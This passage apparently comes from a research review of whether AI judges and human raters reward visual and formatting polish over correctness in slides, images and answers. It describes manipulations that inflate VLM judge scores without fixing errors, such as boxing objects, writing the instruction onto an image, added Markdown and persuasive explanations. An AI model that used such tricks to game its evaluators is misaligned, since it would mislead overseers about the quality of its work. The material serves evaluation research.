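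A newer study used distortion that left the words intelligible. Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025) played people short passages, such as part of a job application, in either a clear voice or a tinny one like that from a cheap microphone. Scientific American reports that they had some listeners transcribe the recordings to make sure people understood them. Listeners still rated the tinny voices as less credible, less intelligent and less hirable. The effect also appeared with computer-generated voices, so it doesn't depend on a particular human speaker.

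Psychologists usually explain these results by *processing fluency*, or how easy it feels to take something in. People notice that a message is hard work but often blame the content when the cause is the microphone. Schwarz (2018) argues that people use this feeling of ease to judge both beauty and truth, so something that is easy to look at may seem more likely to be true. There is some evidence of this for visual design. Bild and colleagues describe an experiment by Reber and Schwarz (1999) in which people were less likely to believe a claim printed in a low-contrast colour. USC also mentions Newman's finding that people are more likely to believe a claim shown next to a photo, even when the photo is no evidence for it, and slide generators often add stock photos to claims.

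A VLM may have nothing like a feeling of ease, so this explanation might not apply to model judges. They could still have the bias if they learned from ratings by people who had it.

### Lectures and lessons

The most famous study of style and substance in teaching is Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly's *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973). They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behaviour, and had him give a lively lecture full of contradictions, invented words and non sequiturs. Three audiences, totalling 55 educators and mental-health professionals, mostly rated it favourably.

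Critics pointed out that the study had no comparison lecture and didn't test what anyone had learned. It included only the polished, wrong version from the four-version test. It therefore can't show how much the actor's charm contributed, which would take a dull version of the same nonsense, or whether the audience would have rated a lecture with real content higher. Listeners may also have been polite to a guest speaker, or assumed that the parts they couldn't follow were above their heads.

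Later researchers varied the lecturer's expressiveness and the amount of content separately. *Educational Seduction* (Abrami, Leventhal and Perry, 1982) combined the results of these experiments and found that expressiveness had a substantial effect on students' ratings but a small one on their test scores. The reverse was true for the amount of content. This is more troubling than the original experiment because it suggests that student ratings respond mainly to delivery even when the differences in content are large enough to affect learning.

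Students also misjudge how much they have learned. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Carpenter and colleagues made two short videos of an instructor using the same script to explain why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, she stood upright, made eye contact and spoke fluently, and in the other she slouched over her notes and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember about twice as much as those who saw the halting one, but the two groups remembered about the same amount.

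In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019), students in introductory physics courses at Harvard took one class as a well-delivered lecture and another as active problem-solving, with the order depending on their group. They scored higher on a test after the active class but felt they had learned more from the lecture, and each difference was about half a standard deviation. This isn't a clean test of production quality, because the classes differed in much more than polish, with only the active one making students struggle with problems. But it does show that raters can feel they learned more from the worse lesson, and many rating forms for educational videos ask about that feeling.

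Pictures can also make students like a lesson more without helping them learn. In *When Graphics Improve Liking but Not Learning from Online Lessons*, Sung and Mayer (2012) gave students an online lesson with relevant pictures, interesting but irrelevant ones, merely decorative ones, or none. All three kinds of picture made students more satisfied with the lesson, but only the relevant ones improved recall. Interesting but irrelevant material, which education researchers call *seductive details*, can even reduce learning. A typical example is a story about a golfer struck by lightning in a lesson on how lightning forms. In their meta-analysis *Keep It Coherent*, Sundararajan and Adesope (2020) estimated the average reduction in learning at about a third of a standard deviation.

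In the algebra deck, the elegant parabola helps if it shows where the roots are. A photo of a rocket launch next to the formula might distract students from the algebra, but it would probably raise their satisfaction about as much. If so, training a model judge on satisfaction ratings would not teach it to prefer the parabola.

Less is known about how learners rate the videos they find online. Jones, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Slop” in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*, say that how learners judge the quality of educational content "remains poorly studied". They screened 1,082 biochemistry and cell biology videos from YouTube and TikTok in early 2025 and classed 57 of them (5.3%) as probably AI-generated and low-quality. These videos did not differ significantly from the full set in views, likes or comments. Viewers may be unable to tell the difference, or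 may not care, but the evidence is weak because 57 videos is a small sample and view counts also depend on what the platforms recommend.

### When polish is a fair cue

Higher ratings for polished work are sometimes justified, because good design can help people do better. In Perrig and colleagues' experiment, users of the better-looking app called it more usable and also seemed to answer more questions about its content correctly. If the attractive version really worked better for them, their usability ratings were partly right.

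A meta-analysis of 25 studies and 3,025 people by Thielsch et al. (2019) found that attractive interfaces improved users' performance by only 0.12 standard deviations on average, though the effect varied widely between studies. A newer meta-analysis, described in the University of Wuppertal's *Aesthetics as a performance booster* (2026), covers 31 studies and 18,794 people and finds a small to medium benefit. It only includes studies in which users noticed the difference in looks, which may partly explain the larger effect. Both analyses are about performance with digital interfaces, such as speed and accuracy, and neither shows that an attractive lesson is more likely to be correct.

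Polish can also be evidence about the author. Someone who fixes the spacing on every slide may well have checked the formulas too. Bild and colleagues say that inferences from ease of processing are often justified, since a muddled argument is harder to follow than a logical one. Newman et al. (2014) note that people seem to rely on such cues most when they have little other information. A student who doesn't know the quadratic formula can't check it, but can reasonably guess that the more careful-looking deck is correct.

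How good a guess it is depends on how much more often careful authors produce polished work than careless ones do. Suppose half of all lessons come from careful authors, and that 80% of careful authors but only 20% of careless ones make polished slides. Then a polished deck has an 80% chance of coming from a careful author. Now suppose everyone gets a slide generator, and the shares rise to 95% and 90%. A polished deck then has about a 51% chance of coming from a careful author, hardly better than a coin flip. (All these numbers are invented.)

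Polish used to be informative because it took time and skill, and people who didn't care about their work were less likely to put in the effort. Jones and colleagues point out that time and effort are no longer barriers for people who use generative AI. They define slop by the absence of human care, so a beautiful video can be slop. Raters who learned to trust polish when it took more effort may keep trusting it for some time after it is no longer very informative. Old ratings stay the same, so a judge trained on them could learn a rule of thumb that was sensible when the ratings were made but is now out of date.

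Polish may still be some evidence of accuracy. A stronger AI model might both design better slides and make fewer mistakes, in which case a judge that relied on polish could rank different generators in the right order. Polish would be much less useful for choosing among ten drafts from the same generator. The same model made all of them, so a better palette in one draft is little reason to think that its formulas are right.

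A judge that can check the formula directly has much less need to rely on visual polish. A student who can't do algebra has a good excuse for trusting an attractive slide deck, but a model that knows the quadratic formula doesn't.

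## Experiments that change the look and keep the content

The most direct way to test whether a judge relies on polish is to restyle something without changing its content and have the judge score it again. Researchers have mostly done this with text answers, single pictures and screenshots from simple games, so applying their results to slide decks, web pages and videos takes some guesswork.

### Formatting in text answers

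In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues gave the name "beauty bias" to a judge's preference for answers decorated with formatting and emoji. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalogue of biases in text judges, listed beauty bias among those that earlier work had identified.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) had AI judges compare chatbots' answers with a baseline, both overall and on five criteria. Across the chatbots, overall scores correlated at 0.999 with style scores and at 0.88 with correctness scores. The researchers also edited the top-scoring chatbot's answers. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered its score by 13%, while compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63% and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone by 96%.

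The sarcastic rewrites were meant to be obnoxious, so a steep penalty for them is reasonable. The 13% is harder to defend. It suggests that *a*, the response to real errors in the scoring model, is weak. We can infer little from it about *h*, the halo from polish, because none of these edits changed how an answer looked.

Later experiments changed only the formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, the bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks Markdown minus the share in which it picks plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, which would mean picking Markdown in 88% of pairs and plain prose in 12% if it never declared a tie. GPT-4o scored only 0.10, so not all judges strongly prefer Markdown. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 for Markdown but −0.12 for length, meaning it slightly preferred shorter answers, so the preference for Markdown isn't just a preference for longer ones.

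Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's Markdown score to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's to 0.49. Adding a rubric to the reasoning and running each pair in both orders gave worse results, with higher scores of 0.74 and 0.73. Some public leaderboards now statistically adjust their rankings for style effects like this.

Both answers in each pair had the same content, so the judges may have used Markdown only as a tie-breaker. If so, formatting would not change the verdict when one answer is clearly wrong. RM-Bench's crossed pairs are better evidence that formatting can outweigh an error.

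Headings and bullet points are the closest thing in text to slide layout, but a text judge reads them as hash signs and asterisks rather than seeing the formatted page. These results therefore apply more directly to judges that read a slide's source code, such as the one in *SLATE*, than to judges that look at screenshots.

Small formatting tests can also mislead. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in which the judge sees the same correct answer twice, once with a bullet in front of it, and picks the more faithful version. The result depends on the answer's length, because a bullet is a much larger share of a one-word answer than of a paragraph. The test also always shows the two versions in the same order, so a preference for one position would look like a preference for or against bullets. A similar test on slides would need to specify how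 much of each slide the new theme changes.

Most of the judges in these studies are a generation or more behind current models, but newer ones still respond to irrelevant cues. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) had models including GPT-6.1 Sol mark identical documents under different filenames. In one run with uploaded files, the average mark was 4.77 under a neutral name and 4.49 under a name that mentioned Claude. The study used only four documents, and a filename isn't part of a document's look. But it also found that a bias that averaged zero over all the documents was large on individual ones, which is useful to know for any test of polish.

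### Surface cues inside the judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* slightly reworded answers or attached irrelevant remarks to them, such as a label crediting the answer to GPT-2 or a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. On a 10-point scale, unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 on average, while favourable ones raised them by only 0.02. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was 0.85 and the rise was 0.24.

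If visual design works the same way, an ugly deck loses more points than a beautiful one gains. The four-version test can't show this because it includes only a plain look and a polished one. Adding a deck with an ordinary, competent design would show whether the judge is lowering scores for plain decks or raising them for polished ones.

The researchers also examined the judges' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. Biased inputs shifted these numbers in consistent directions. Adding the same shift while the judge read a clean answer reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it while the judge read a biased answer returned the score close to normal. Random shifts of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect or less. So at least some surface cues affect scores through a specific and fairly simple change inside the model.

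In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 answers in Markdown and made copies with the markup removed and the words unchanged. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features, to find the features that responded most consistently to Markdown. Switching off ten of them raised the accuracy of six reward models on RM-Bench's hard split by an average of 7.3 percentage points. The answers had not changed, so those features were probably causing some of the mistakes.

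A judge may have the information it needs and not use it. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of 50 judges. Across eight benchmarks, the classifiers identified the right preference more reliably than the judges' own verdicts did. The researchers also intervened inside 41 of the judges and found that surface biases ran through internal pathways.

All of this work is on text. Most formatting features in *SteerRM* were in the first few layers, where language models process surface patterns such as Markdown symbols. A VLM first passes a slide through an image encoder. Good design is also a much less uniform pattern than Markdown, so a VLM may not represent it in just ten features that someone can switch off.

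### Retouched pictures

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, ran the main experiment on images. They gave eight VLMs 500 AI-generated pictures and asked how well each one matched an instruction. Many pictures were wrong by design. For example, the instruction might ask for three flamingos in a meadow when the picture came from a request for four flamingos in a rainforest. The researchers then manipulated the pictures in eight ways:

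- increasing the brightness
- changing the gamma, which shifts the midtones
- adding a black border
- applying a beauty filter to faces
- drawing boxes around the main objects
- writing the words "Reference Image" on the picture
- writing a keyword from the instruction on it
- writing the whole instruction on it

None of these makes a wrong picture right, so an ideal judge's scores would stay the same. Averaging the published results for five of the judges over the different types of picture gives these changes:

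| Judge | Original score | Brighter | Gamma | Black border | Instruction written on | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +3% | +2% | +4% | +6% | +11% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +4% | +5% | +8% | +5% | −1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +2% | +6% | +2% | +19% | +51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +3% | +3% | +2% | +8% | −1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +10% | +4% | +10% | +62% | +11% |

(The column for boxes leaves out outdoor scenes, which had no objects to box.)

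The largest increases came from boxes and written instructions, which do more than change the look. A box marks where to look, and an instruction written on the picture gives the judge matching words to read. Changes to brightness, gamma and borders are closer to pure presentation and raised scores by 2% to 10%. These percentages are relative to low scores, so GPT-4.1's 3% rise for brightness is about 0.05 points. Brightening might also make some objects easier to see, which would justify part of the rise.

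The beauty filter, the manipulation most like polish, had no consistent effect across the judges. Four of the eight scored filtered faces higher and four scored them lower, with changes ranging from −8.3% for GPT-4o to +3.8% for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but one of their measures makes the effect look more widespread than it is. They count an attack as successful if the average score for a type of picture rises at all. By that standard, 65% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 68% of those on GPT-4o succeeded, but about half would succeed if the manipulations only added noise.

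Combining two manipulations raised scores slightly more than using one. For each type of picture, the researchers tried every pair of manipulations on GPT-4.1-mini and reported the strongest. On indoor scenes, the best single manipulation raised scores by 17.1% and the best pair by 22.9%. On animals, the increases were 14.0% and 14.2%. Since the reported pairs were the best of many, the true gain from combining is probably smaller.

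The effect also appeared when the judge compared two pictures. The researchers generated a second set of pictures from the same instructions, and GPT-4.1-mini compared the two sets in both orders. For four of the five types of picture, the first set initially won no more often than the second. After the researchers manipulated the first set, it won more often. A small bias is enough to change the result when the sets are nearly equal in quality, as sets from the same generator should be. The same applies to drafts of one lesson from one slide generator.

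Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial or stylistic changes that don't affect how well the picture matches the instruction, but this did not reduce the average rise in scores. Across the seven manipulations they tested this way, scores rose by 5.4% with the warning and 5.2% without it. When they asked the judge to reason first, scores rose by 5.3%. Reasoning reduced the effect of black borders from 10.4% to 7.4%, but boxes, which had slightly lowered scores before, now raised them by 4.1%. The researchers suggest that boxes guide the judge's attention as it reasons.

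A slide deck contains much more text than these pictures, and its accuracy depends mostly on that text. The closest parallel to the written instruction would be a deck that repeats the request in its headings, such as "A clear, accurate introduction to the quadratic formula", which a developer could easily test for. The parallel to a box is a highlighted formula, which is common in slides. GPT-4o's 51% rise is a reason to check whether highlighting a wrong formula makes a judge more likely to accept it. We can't infer much about professional themes from the results for brightness and borders, because themes change many things at once.

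### Coloured words

Slides also use colour to emphasise words. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, rendered 100 short sentences as images and asked four VLMs whether each was positive, neutral or negative. Each sentence mixed positive and negative words, as in "The new system is excellent but has terrible design". The researchers coloured either the positive or the negative words in six hues at three intensities, and compared the answers with those for all-black text.

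With positive scored as +1 and negative as −1, Qwen2-VL-7B's average score rose by as much as 0.42 when positive words were green or blue, and fell by as much as 0.48 when negative words were red. The two LLaVA models' averages moved by at most 0.03 and 0.06 in either direction. These are the largest shifts among 36 colour conditions, so they overstate the typical effect.

In longer texts with positive words in one half and negative words in the other, colour had no effect on Qwen2-VL-7B because the model always answered according to the second half.

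The four models are small and old, and they were tested on sentiment, not on judging quality. People might also read a green "excellent" as the author's emphasis. Still, this is direct evidence that a word's colour can change how a VLM interprets a sentence. A plain slide with one coloured phrase is fairly similar to the short sentences, but a full deck is more like the long texts, where the model's other tendencies may matter more than colour.

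### A nearly null result from restyled games

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, found that restyling had almost no effect on average. Their benchmark, GridWM-Judge, uses a simple game where a character moves around a grid, picks up keys, opens doors and tries to reach a goal. The judge receives a storyboard of frames and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the character achieved the goal. The game software records the right answer.

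Zhang and colleagues changed the colour, contrast, brightness or sharpness of the frames and compared the verdicts on 1,080 matched items from ten models. Restyling turned 46 correct verdicts into wrong ones and 55 wrong verdicts into correct ones, so accuracy rose by 0.008. Adding mild image noise raised it by 0.015. Showing the frames in reverse order had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 0.041. They made 180 comparisons for these three changes, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

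This is in some ways better evidence than the picture study because the right answers are certain, nobody wrote hints on the images, and the judges include more recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the items were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of restyling on accuracy would be about −1.0 to +2.7 percentage points. The true interval is wider because the items come from only 18 sets of game runs, but a large average loss looks unlikely.

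The lack of significant comparisons is weaker evidence because each comparison was small. The 60 restyling comparisons work out at 18 items each, and more than two-thirds of those 18 verdicts would have had to flip in the same direction for a result to stay significant after correction for 180 tests.

Average accuracy can also hide a bias towards leniency. If restyling made a judge more willing to say yes, the judge would accept more successful runs, which raises accuracy, and more failed ones, which lowers it. The two changes could roughly cancel, as the biases on individual documents did in *Same Text, Different Filename*. About 9% of verdicts changed between right and wrong after restyling. To detect polish bias, researchers would need to report results for successful and failed runs separately.

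Some of the judges were also stable because they gave nearly every run the same answer, so changing the colours made little difference. With all the frames in a single image, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each accepted only 6% of the successful runs, and Qwen3-32B accepted all of them but couldn't tell any from its matched failure. Zhang and colleagues make this point and recommend measuring stability together with the ability to tell success from failure.

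The experiment shows that arbitrary changes of colour and sharpness do little harm on average, which is reassuring for a developer who wants to swap one readable theme for another. It doesn't test whether judges favour beautiful design, because the restyled frames weren't meant to look better.

The storyboards do resemble the sampled frames that video judges receive. The arrangement of the frames may affect these judges more than the frames' appearance. When the researchers sent the frames of successful runs as separate images instead of one combined image, 36% of verdicts changed. The two formats also differed in prompt wording and run date, so layout may not explain all of the changed verdicts. A similar test for slides could send a deck both as separate images and as one contact sheet.

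### Do yes-or-no questions protect a judge?

GridWM-Judge uses a yes-or-no question with a definite answer, while Hwang and colleagues asked for a score. We can't tell from these studies whether the narrower question protected the judges in the game study from being swayed by appearance, because the studies also used different models, images and edits, and neither tested the same judge with both kinds of question on the same restyled images.

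Narrow questions probably help, because the colour palette has little bearing on a question such as whether the denominator on slide four is 2a. In the park example from Zou and colleagues, the VLM answered the direct question correctly but got the comparison wrong.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from text. In the study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and factual accuracy. Judges agreed with one another on 88.2% of attribute comparisons but only 74.0% of overall verdicts. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how judges weigh the attributes to reach an overall verdict, and asking about a single attribute mostly avoids that weighing.

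But judges who agree can still be wrong, because they can share a bias. The judges also agreed much less about facts than about most other attributes. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of this disagreement is expected, since disagreeing about facts is a common reason to pick different winners. Even so, asking specifically about accuracy doesn't guarantee a reliable answer.

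A judge may also lean heavily towards one answer on yes-or-no questions, and small changes to the prompt can shift this tendency. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to give a structured rationale along with its verdict on each game, it rejected 88% of failed runs, up from 54%, but accepted only 45% of successful ones, down from 83%. It got both runs right in 40% of matched pairs, barely up from 37%, so it had become stricter without becoming clearly better at telling success from failure.

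A narrow question also doesn't help if the judge can't read the image. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the frames with written facts about what happened in each run, GPT-5.4 got both runs right in 77% of matched pairs, up from 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 60% to 93%. For a slide deck, this suggests giving the judge both the slide and the formula's text, extracted from the file, when asking about the formula.

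The question also has to be narrow. "Is the formula on slide four correct?" directs the judge to the error. "Is everything in this deck accurate?" is also a yes-or-no question, but it leaves the judge almost as much freedom as a score from 1 to 5. A developer who doesn't know where the errors are would have to ask about every formula and claim separately. To test whether separate questions protect against polish, a researcher could run the four-version test twice on the same decks, once with an accuracy score and once with separate questions, and compare how many errors polish makes the judge miss each time.

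## Experiments that damage the content and keep the look

The opposite test damages the content and keeps the design. In the algebra example, a tester deletes only the 2 from the formula in the handsome deck and checks whether the judge's score changes.

If the wrong deck still outscores a plain, correct one, the judge may have failed in one of three ways. It may not detect the missing 2. It may register the error but still give full marks for accuracy, which a separate question about the denominator can reveal. Or it may deduct half a point when only a whole point would have put the plain deck ahead. A sharper image might help in the first case, but not in the second.

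### Slides with typos, crooked boxes and clashing fonts

The most detailed test of judges on damaged slides is *VLM-SlideEval*, by three researchers at Microsoft. They took 100 public PowerPoint decks and selected 234 slides that each had at least three visible text elements. Software then damaged every slide in three separate ways, at ten levels of severity:

- **Geometry:** it moved, stretched and squashed the boxes. At full severity, the random shifts had a standard deviation of a fifth of the slide's width.
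- **Style:** it swapped fonts, changed type sizes, lowered contrast and added clashing colours such as pure red.
- **Text:** it put typos into 2% to 25% of the characters, deleted some text boxes and inserted irrelevant ones with phrases like "lorem ipsum".

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5. The study ran GPT-5 at two reasoning settings and counts these as two models. Each prompt asked for one score on layout, style or text quality, from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 100.

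The researchers then compared how different models ranked slides with the same severity of damage. On geometry and style, the correlation between two models often exceeded 0.80. The lowest correlation on geometry was about 0.78, between GPT-4o and o3. On text, the highest correlation was only about 0.55, between GPT-5's minimal and high reasoning settings.

This suggests that judges score layout and style more consistently than text. If a developer adds the three scores together, agreement between judges on the total comes mostly from the design. Two judges could then rank decks in much the same order even if neither assessed the content well.

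Some of the gap may come from how the software damaged the slides. At a given severity, it added typos to every slide at about the same rate, so the slides may not have differed much in text quality. But a random shift can ruin one layout and leave another intact, which gives the models clearer differences to agree on.

Agreement between models doesn't measure accuracy, so models that disagree about text may still be tracking the damage. On the 100-point scale, GPT-5's text scores correlated with the true severity at about 0.75, up from about 0.51 on the 5-point scale. For geometry and style, the finer scale only made the scores less consistent from one severity level to the next. A developer might therefore do best with a fine scale for text and a coarse one for geometry and style.

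The larger limitation is that "text quality" here meant clear wording, correct spelling and short bullets. A neatly typed wrong formula could meet all of those criteria. The software had an option to restore the original numbers after adding typos, which rules out errors like the missing 2. *VLM-SlideEval* therefore shows how judges respond to sloppy text, but not to false statements.

It does contain one test of whole-deck content, in which the researchers shuffled the slides and asked the models to restore the original order. Kendall's rank correlation with the true order was between 0.04 and 0.12, which means the models ordered 52% to 56% of slide pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A perfect score is not a reasonable expectation, because some decks have more than one sensible order. But a judge that does this badly is unlikely to penalise a lesson for using the quadratic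 formula three slides before introducing it. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

### Errors that the judge doesn't see

In *SlideLab*, Vats, Sharma and Wang (2026) falsified numbers in slide decks made from research papers. In other tests, they degraded figures, dropped slides or shuffled them. Their evaluator, ConfArena, detected all four kinds of problem. It simulates a conference talk. One model, the examiner, compares each slide image in turn with the original paper, looking for unsupported claims and wrong numbers. Other models play audience members, who see only the slides and ask questions when something is unclear.

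This is good evidence that a judge can catch a false number on a well-designed slide if it has the source and is specifically told to compare the slide with it. The language-teaching benchmark *SLATE* also plants errors in its slides, including wrong grammar rules in otherwise fluent text.

A judge can miss a defect in a web page because it never takes the action that triggers it. *WebRISE* took working pages and introduced 25 defects in how they update after a user action. Its method lists the states that a page should be able to reach, then has an AI agent carry out each change between states in a browser and check the result. This caught 16 of the 25 defects. A simpler method, which checks whether individual actions have the expected result, caught eight if any answer short of a clear yes counted as a detection, and only one if a clear no was required.

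With 25 defects, the 95% confidence interval for the better method runs from about 43% to 82%. In a separate sample of 100 pairs of working and broken pages, the same method caught 97 broken pages with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 95 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. Those faults were probably easier to find. Switching models changed the count by only two, whereas changing what the judge had to check at least doubled detections in the 25-defect test. That suggests a developer would gain more from better checks than from a stronger model.

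A judge may also receive the evidence but make little use of it. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models on 1,804 items, most of them a question about an image and an answer. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers had changed something. When they replaced the image with an unrelated one, for instance, the score should have fallen because the answer no longer matched what the judge could see.

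The researchers express each fall as a share of the largest fall possible. If a judge first gives an answer 9, the most it can take off is 8 points, so a drop to 5 counts as 0.5. The table gives average results for several judges, all but GPT-4.1 mini with extended reasoning switched on:

| Judge | Image replaced by a black one | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
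| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Almost every judge reacted strongly when the answer didn't fit the question, a mismatch it could detect from the text alone. Many reacted weakly when the answer didn't fit the image. These included GPT-5.1 and o3, which are strong reasoning models, so general ability doesn't guarantee that a judge will check the image. But Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did well, which shows that this weakness isn't inherent to VLMs.

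Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three judges and let them answer "N/A", which a judge might reasonably do when asked to score an answer about a black rectangle. The judges used this option on 6% to 26% of the items, and their overall reliability scores on the remaining items were slightly lower than before. Forcing the judges to give a number therefore doesn't explain the problem.

In a further test, a prompt made the judge inspect the question, image and answer one at a time before giving a score. Overall reliability, averaged over nine kinds of change, rose from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B. It barely changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained specifically as a judge, and a simpler prompt that just told this model to check all three inputs made it less reliable.

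These results don't carry over directly to slides, because the judges in these experiments used the image as evidence for judging a text answer, whereas a judge of slides evaluates the image itself. The risk of neglecting the image is greatest when a judge receives the same content in two forms, such as a web page's code and its screenshot. A judge that neglects the screenshot may approve a page whose label is correct in the code but covered by another element on the screen.

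### Seeing the error and not marking it down

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge misses an error and how often it detects one but doesn't penalise it. They took correct answers about images and changed a visual detail, such as a colour, a count or a position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. A judge failed if it scored the altered answer at least as high as the correct one. The researchers also asked each judge the underlying question about the image directly.

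| Judge | Failed, and got the direct question wrong | Failed, but got the direct question right | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after further training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

More than half of each judge's failures happened when the model could answer the question if asked directly. Park and colleagues call the whole problem *perceptual judgment bias*. The direct question is an imperfect check on what the judge detected, since a model might detect a detail only when asked about it, or guess correctly. The models are also small, and the split could be different for larger ones.

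The researchers also made a set of altered answers with both a wrong visual detail and bad reasoning. The untrained judges picked the correct answer over these more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over 10 percentage points when only the visual detail was wrong. The bad reasoning evidently gave them another reason to reject the answer. If slides work the same way, judges will catch a wrong formula more often in an untidy deck than in a tidy one. The four-version test looks for this interaction.

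The further training in the table used about 3,000 examples. Each had a correct answer, a fluent one with a wrong visual detail, and one with both a wrong detail and bad reasoning. The training rewarded the model for ranking them in that order. This reduced both kinds of failure, with the larger drop in cases where the judge could answer the question itself. A developer could make similar training examples for slides by planting errors in polished decks.

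### Preferring the more informative answer

In Zou and colleagues' park example, a VLM chose an answer it could have known was wrong. They call the preference behind this choice *informativeness bias* and measure it as the judge's accuracy when the more informative of two answers is better, minus its accuracy when the more informative answer is worse. GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.3% in the first case and 26.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, in the second, which gives a bias of 59 points.

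The longer answer is usually the more informative one, so the bias might have been a preference for length. To test this, the researchers kept only pairs of nearly equal length. GPT-4o's bias fell to 44.6 points, so length explains some of the bias but not most of it.

The *image reliance score* is the judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. Across six models, it ranged from −1.0 to 2.9 percentage points on one benchmark and from 1.9 to 4.0 on another.

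A judge that uses images can still get a low score. The text may be enough to predict people's preference in most pairs, or the image may correct some verdicts and make others wrong. The first explanation fits the higher scores on pairs where the more informative answer was wrong, since a judge can hardly get those right without looking at the image. Similarly, screenshots added less than a percentage point to GPT-4.1's agreement with experts on web pages. The model may have neglected them, or the code may have already contained most of what it needed.

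Two attempted fixes give the judge a reference answer to check against. In the simpler one, the judge writes the reference by answering the question itself. GPT-4o's accuracy on the pairs where the more informative answer was wrong rose from 26.3% to 31.8%, but its overall accuracy fell slightly because it started rejecting true details that its own answer had left out. In the second, called BIRCH, the judge corrects both candidate answers against the image and merges them into one reference. This raised accuracy on those pairs to 45.3% and overall accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. In a timing test on another model, BIRCH roughly doubled the time per judgment.

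Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o got more than half of the hard pairs wrong. Zou and colleagues note that a judge sometimes prefers the informative wrong answer even when its corrected reference is accurate. A slide judge given the correct formula may likewise need an explicit rule for how many points to deduct for a wrong one.

Something similar seems to happen with charts. In *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of data visualisations, charts with axes and a frame but no data often got high scores for fidelity because they followed the conventions of good chart design. Dashboards with a unified visual style often got high scores for insight and readability even when they had no logical structure. These results are closer to polish bias than anything in the studies of text answers. The judges probably saw that the data was missing, since an empty chart is hard to overlook, but we can't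 be sure without asking them directly.

These are observations, though, not experiments, since nobody removed the data from a good chart to see how the scores changed. They come from an analysis of cases in which at least one model's score differed from the human score by more than a point. Examples selected that way show judges at their worst and can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

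### Explanations that make judges more lenient

A wrong formula in a lesson usually comes with support, such as a derivation or a worked example. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* tested the effect of such support most directly. It gave 14 judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with each answer.

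| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Even without explanations, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Any plausible explanation made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. On average, their ability to tell the two apart didn't clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the increase in accepted wrong answers.

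If polish has the same kind of effect, it matters most in crossed pairs, where one deck is polished but wrong and the other is plain but correct. The leniency would help the wrong deck gain on the correct one. If both decks were equally polished, both would benefit, so the correct one would keep its lead.

However, polish may not work this way. Generic explanations that weren't specific to the answer made judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. The judges were responding to support for the particular answer, and a professional theme doesn't support a particular formula. In the algebra deck, a neat worked example that uses the wrong formula and arrives at 4 and 6 would be closer to that kind of support.

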